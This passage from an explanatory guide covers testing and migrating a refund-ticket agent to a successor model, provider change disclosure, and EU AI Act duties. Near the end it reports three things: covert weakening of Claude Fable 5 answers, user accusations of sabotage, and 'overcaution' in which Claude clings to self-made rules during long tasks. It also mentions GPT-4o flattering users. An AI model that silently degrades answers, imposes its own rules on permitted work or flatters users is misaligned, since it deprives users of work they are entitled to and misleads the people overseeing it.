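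The test tools can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its hosted Evals service and for prompts stored on its platform. An owner who kept the refund tests only there had to move them before using them to judge a new model.

### Running both models on the same tickets

In the fifth step, often called *shadow testing*, each live ticket goes to both models, and the old one handles it as usual. The agent program lets the successor use read-only tools but records its refunds, messages and edits instead of carrying them out. Staff can then compare what the successor would have done with what the old model did.

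The two runs can interfere with each other. If the old model refunds a duplicate charge first, the successor will find the refund when it looks up the payment and will correctly do nothing. The program can avoid this by saving the payment records when the ticket arrives and giving both models that copy. It also has to return a made-up result for each action it blocks, so the successor's later steps are less realistic than its first ones.

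In a shadow test, the customer replies to the old model's messages, so from the second message on, the successor is continuing a conversation that it might have handled differently. Shadow testing is therefore good evidence about the first refund decision in a ticket but weaker evidence about a long exchange.

When the successor starts to act, the program should assign each ticket to one model, for example by ticket number, because a customer could otherwise get two different decisions in the same conversation. Refunds waiting for approval should stay with the model that proposed them, and the owner should complete or cancel them before the old model is retired.

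### A timetable for 60 days

Suppose the ticket agent uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic deprecated on Monday, 23 November 2026. The owner could divide the 60 days like this:

| Dates | Work | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 November | Find all uses; run and save the old model's final tests | The old model fails; find out why first |
| 30 November–4 December | Remove rejected settings; test Opus 5.5 with the old instructions | It breaks a "never allowed" rule or misses a limit; go on to the instructions |
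| 7–18 December | Adapt the instructions and repeat the whole suite | No version has passed by 18 December; start testing a second model |
| 21 December–3 January | Shadow testing | The successor proposes a forbidden action or makes significantly more refund errors |
| 4–8 January | 5% of tickets | A forbidden action, or three wrong refund decisions |
| 11–15 January | 25% of tickets | A forbidden action, or eight wrong refund decisions |
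| 18–21 January | All tickets, with the old model ready to take over | Either of the same problems continues |
| 22 January | The old model returns errors | Refunds go to a tested fallback or to staff |

The table schedules shadow testing for this period because the holidays take up much of it. Fewer staff are available then, but the successor can't harm anyone while its decisions are only recorded. Staff can grade those decisions in January, before they release the first 5%.

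With 1,000 refund tickets a month, two weeks of shadow testing would give about 467 comparisons, more than the 214 runs per version needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% of tickets handled correctly. The live stages give much weaker evidence. Five days at 5% include only about eight refund tickets, and five days at 25% about 42. Even if staff check them all, a model that had fallen to 80% would reach the limits of three and eight errors only about 20% and 62% of the time, respectively, compared with about 4% and 5% for a model still at 90%. The live stages are mainly useful for finding faults that shadow testing can't reveal, such as a refund call that the payment server rejects.

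Five full checks at $150 each (one of the old model, one of the successor and three after changes to the instructions) would cost $750, and the shadow runs would bring the total to about $820. Staff time would probably cost more than that.

If no replacement has passed every group of tasks by the middle of January, the agent can still sort tickets and draft replies with a model that passes those groups, while people handle the refunds. The owner should not switch to an unsuitable model just because the date is near. OpenAI also says developers may be able to get dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown if they ask its sales team.

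### Withdrawals without notice and fallback models

A provider's retirement timetable doesn't help if a model is withdrawn suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Agents that depended on either model needed a substitute for the 19 days until the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic's list of deprecations doesn't include the withdrawal, so an agent's owner who monitored only that list would have missed it.

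A *fallback model* is one the agent program can switch to when its usual model is unavailable. It should not be exposed to the same cause of failure. In June, the two withdrawn models would have been poor fallbacks for each other. An older Anthropic model would have been a better choice, but it would not help if Anthropic's whole service failed or the company closed the customer's account. A model from another provider protects against more of these cases, but it requires a second contract, a second set of instructions and sharing customers' details with another company.

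The fallback model has to pass the release gate with its own instructions, because wording tuned to one model may work badly with another. If it passes everything except refunds, it can take over the other tickets. When the program switches to the fallback, it should alert the owner and hand any half-finished refund to staff, since the fallback might issue the refund a second time.

An unused fallback may no longer be available when the owner needs it. AWS warns that customers can lose access to an older model on Bedrock if they don't use it for a long time. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Running the 200 regression tasks on the fallback once a month would keep it in use and show whether it still works, for about $30. The fallback will have a retirement date too, and the owner should try to keep both models from being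 retired in the same month.

### Suspending an agent until it passes again

*Recursive Governance*, a paper written for financial institutions, requires an agent to stop when its model version changes. This rule would create much more work for some owners than for others. Before an agent in the highest risk class may resume, it needs tests against hostile instructions, tests of extreme values in its tool calls and at least 500 samples of its reasoning. People must read and approve at least a tenth of those samples.

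For the ticket agent, 500 runs would cost about $75, and reviewing 50 samples at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours. Stopping the agent would be a bigger burden, since two days without it would send about 67 refund tickets to staff, along with everything else it handles. An agent that used the alias `deepseek-chat` would have stopped nine times in nineteen months, and twice in one week in September 2025. If a company runs several agents on the same model, they would all stop together, leaving staff less time to cover for each one.

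This keeps customers from depending on a model before the owner has tested it. The paper has no evidence on how often that would prevent harm. Its simulation used artificial data and tested other parts of the proposal. The paper's baseline also needs reasoning text that some providers hide.

Pinning avoids most of the disruption, because the owner can test the successor while the old model keeps working, so a planned migration doesn't require any suspension. Suspending the agent still makes sense when a provider redirects requests or replaces the model behind an alias, because the agent is then already running on a model nobody has approved. Even then, a support desk could suspend only refunds and other actions that are hard to reverse, and let the agent keep drafting replies for staff to check. A bank whose agent approves loans has more reason to suspend it completely.

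## Judging what providers disclose about updates

An owner who is choosing a provider, or deciding how often to test the current one, needs to know which changes the provider is likely to announce. Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard for this in August 2026. It has 29 questions for companies that serve their own models, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and outside testing. Four more questions apply to hosts that serve other companies' models.

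The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the highest total, 23, and Meta the lowest, 8. Cohere had 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its share of the available points (62.9%) was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.2%). Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four, and Fireworks got two.

These totals don't help a buyer much. A provider can earn up to three points for long notice before it retires a model, but only one for describing how an existing model's behavior has changed. The individual answers are more informative:

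| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers that had it |
|---|---|
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Descriptions of changed behavior in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that a program can read | 2 of 9 |
| The exact model version behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
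| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 of 9, in part |
| A public way to verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

The second row has two numbers because the paper gives four providers in its text but cites a score of three of nine for the same question.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the providers independently. The scorecard links each score to a quoted passage and a date, so a buyer can check the answers that matter and see whether they are still current. Meta's low score may partly reflect limited access to its hosted service, which had a waiting list during part of the study. A low score means that outsiders couldn't find the information, and it isn't evidence of misconduct.

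*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) ranks companies differently. It rates how completely they document their models and puts xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, while Abraham and Bucknall give xAI 40.5%. The two ratings measure different things, since a company can document a model thoroughly at release and then publish little when it changes. Disclosure of changes matters more to the ticket agent's owner.

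### From a published safety test to the model that answers

Suppose a provider reports that its model refused 98% of requests for other people's private data. Before relying on this figure, the ticket agent's owner would want to know that it describes the model answering the agent's requests. This requires what Abraham and Bucknall call a *chain of custody*, which links the identifier that the model endpoint returns, the snapshot in the safety report and the usage policy that applied to that snapshot.

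For most providers, readers can't trace safety results to a specific snapshot because the safety report names only a family of models. Anthropic comes closest to naming the snapshot. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released version. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers use.

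Outsiders can't verify even an exact version name at any of the nine providers. The usage policies don't help with this, because they cover the whole service rather than particular versions.

GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it in detail. An auditor who wanted to check its safety results would get this far:

1. OpenAI's 40-page safety report gives scores by type of harmful request for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`.
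2. The API offers dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores.
3. The auditor could run similar tests on the dated snapshot. If the results differed, the cause could be a different version, different filters or different test methods.
4. OpenAI's usage policies don't show which revision applied to the tested model.
5. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service for competing products, which might discourage the auditor from testing at all.

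This gap matters less for refunds than for safety. The owner's regression tests run on the live endpoint, so they measure the model and filters actually in use, whatever the provider tested. But a support desk can't easily test how well a model resists skilled attackers, so it has to rely on the provider's results. The scorecard contains no evidence that providers serve different models from those they test, but an outsider can't rule it out.

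Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers could close part of the gap, since Replicate already identifies versions by content hash. But a hash of the model files wouldn't cover a filter or router outside them, so the provider would have to record those separately.

### Terms that restrict outside testing

If providers don't supply proof, outsiders could test the models themselves, but the terms of service may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it directly, prohibiting access for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to build competing products, which may or may not cover benchmarking. The three providers without such restrictions, Meta, AI21 and DeepSeek, scored only 8, 12 and 15 points.

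Providers understandably want to stop rivals from training models on their outputs, but the clauses they use to do this can also affect testing. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Companies that host models can have such rules too, as in Together AI's terms, which prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

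The ticket agent's owner doesn't build language models, so a clause on competing products probably doesn't prohibit private regression tests. An explicit ban on benchmarking is riskier, especially if the owner wants to publish the results or give them to a customer. Getting written permission before buying is safer than arguing about the wording after the provider has closed the account.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The noncommercial condition would probably exclude the ticket agent's owner, who would then benefit only from tests that others publish.

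Europe already has a narrower version for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. Among other conditions, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential data. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise doesn't protect every researcher with an ordinary account.

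### What EU rules require when a model changes

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most agents, to keep their documentation up to date. They must also share some of it with companies that build on the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

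National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit. The amendment didn't postpone the AI Office's new powers over model providers. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so the same authority oversees both the model and the agent program when one company makes both.

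The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from its main training run onward, no matter how its provider later develops it. A provider that retrains or quantizes the ticket agent's model must keep the existing documentation current, but the change doesn't legally create a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

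The European Commission's numerical threshold for modifications never applies to the original developer's own updates, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training computation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The ticket agent's owner could fine-tune a model on old tickets and stay far below that threshold.

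The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to keeping their documentation current and giving relevant information to companies that plan to build on the model. According to ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor, signatories must update the documents for "relevant changes" and keep old versions for up to ten years.

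Models with *systemic risk* have stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the commitments for these models:

- The provider gives the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and explains why the model's risks are acceptable.
- If a change materially undermines that explanation, the provider updates the report. The change could be further training, access to new tools or more computation per answer.
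- If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.
- The AI Office gets access to the updated report within five business days. The provider can delay this by up to 15 business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

Abraham and Bucknall object that governance rules neglect the system around the model. This is only partly true for the most advanced models, because the Code covers system prompts, tools and computation. They object more convincingly that the rules depend on words such as "material", "substantial" and "relevant", and rarely define them in terms of measured behavior. The chapter uses "materially" throughout without giving a number.

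An update might lower the share of refund tickets that the agent handles correctly from 90% to 80%. That matters a great deal to the owner, but the Code's stricter rules concern systemic risks, such as serious effects on public health or security. The provider could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report under them. Even if it had something to report, the full report would go to the AI Office, not to customers.

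### Three triggers applied to two real changes

Abraham and Bucknall would replace the vague words with three *triggers*, each with its own duty. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. The table applies the triggers to the GPT-4o update that flattered users and to the instruction that made Claude Code write less:

| Trigger | Duty | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Claude Code instruction, April 2026 |
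|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability*: a large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full new evaluation | Probably not, since OpenAI's tests looked good | Probably not, since the only reported drop was 3% |
| *Drift*: answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a limit | Updated documentation | Only if enough of the prompts invite flattery | Probably, because answers became shorter |
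| *Component*: a change to system prompts, filters, routing, tools, tokenizers or similar parts | Logged notice within a fixed period | No, because the update retrained the model | Yes |

The GPT-4o update caused the more serious problem, but it might not have set off any of the three triggers for a notice. The drift trigger is the most likely to have detected it, but only if the test prompts included something like a user asking for an opinion on a reckless plan. Factual questions would have revealed little. The component trigger doesn't apply because its list covers only the parts around the model. An obvious fix is to add the model's weights to that list, so that retraining a model under an existing name always requires a notice.

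The component trigger works better for Claude Code, since it requires no measurement and doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm. But the instruction was in effect for only four days, so if providers had a week to log a change, the notice could have appeared after Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A late notice wouldn't prevent a bad week in April, but it would still help an owner trace the cause.

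Limits for the other two triggers are hard to set. Even an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. A capability limit of 3 points on a single run would therefore cause many false alarms, while a limit of 10 would miss most of the changes owners care about. Providers could also tune their models to the official test prompts and let other behavior drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

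A provider can't report a change it doesn't know about, whatever event is supposed to trigger a report. When an update to other code brought back Grok's old instructions in July 2025, xAI would have had nothing to log until it found the cause.

### The case against disclosing every change

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because of the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. Some of these objections are reasonable.

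A provider sometimes has to act before it can write a proper notice. If OpenAI had had to give notice before its emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, users would have had the flattering version for longer. The component trigger avoids this delay by allowing notice afterward. The Code requires a provider to finish an assessment first only if the change undermines the case for the model's safety, which a stricter filter usually doesn't. Customers still need to hear about an urgent fix soon, because a filter written in a hurry may start blocking legitimate tickets.

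Details can also help attackers. If a provider announces exactly which trick a new filter blocks, attackers know to try a different one. The provider could instead publish the date, the affected models and the kind of component that changed, without the rule itself. That would be enough for the ticket agent's owner to decide to run the refund tests.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards weakened its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without notifying the user, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. It had disclosed the practice, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page safety report. By contrast, when its cybersecurity and biology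 restrictions applied, users could see that they had been switched to a less powerful model.

After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguards visible. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred that the company drop the restriction altogether. Whether or not the restriction was justified, hiding it made things harder for honest users. An agent's owner can recognize a refusal, but could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for an ordinary error and spend days looking for a fault in the agent. The case also shows that a provider can disclose a restriction in a public document without notifying the people it affects.

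The suspicion returned in November, when users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine learning work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied this and said the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model. Arbus attributed some reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He also said Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2, including writing low-level computing routines. The accusations are individual accounts without controlled comparisons, so they don't establish sabotage or a hidden update. But outsiders can't confirm the denial, since they can't inspect what Anthropic serves. An owner whose agent writes such routines would want to know about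 the training limit before moving to Fable 5.2.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit public disclosure than to limit disclosure to regulators. A competitor could learn from a detailed account of how a provider routes requests or saves computation. Under the Code, providers send the full report to the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. Customers need far less detail. A notice such as "We changed the routing for this model on 29 August" reveals almost nothing useful to a rival, but it would give an owner who saw complaints rise that day a possible cause to investigate.

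A program could sort the notices, which answers the last objection, that nobody would read them all. If each of five suppliers published one a day, the ticket agent's owner would get more than 1,800 a year and would soon ignore them. The program could select those that name the agent's model, start the endpoint check, and store the rest for the next time something goes wrong. This requires a changelog that software can read, which only two of the nine providers had.

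It seems worth requiring providers to publish a short, dated notice of every deliberate change to a model they serve or its surrounding components, and to give the sensitive details only to a regulator. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation and medicine already have formal rules for reporting changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

### Questions for a provider

Until such rules exist, a buyer has to ask. A small support desk may not be able to negotiate the terms, but a refusal to answer is still useful, because it shows what the owner will have to test. The answers should be in writing, and preferably in the contract:

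1. Does this exact model name always refer to the same weights and settings? What can still change around them?
2. Do you announce changes to filters, routing, system prompts and numerical precision, with a date and the names of the affected models?
3. Can our program read these notices, and can we choose who receives them by email?
4. Which model identifier did you use for your published safety tests, and did the tests include the filters that our requests will pass through?
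5. Can any safeguard weaken or replace an answer without marking the response?
6. Do your terms allow us to run automated regression tests and show the results to customers or auditors?
7. If we send you a request number from a bad ticket, will you tell us what changed that day?
8. Will you give us the documentation that the AI Act requires for companies building on your model, and send us each new version?
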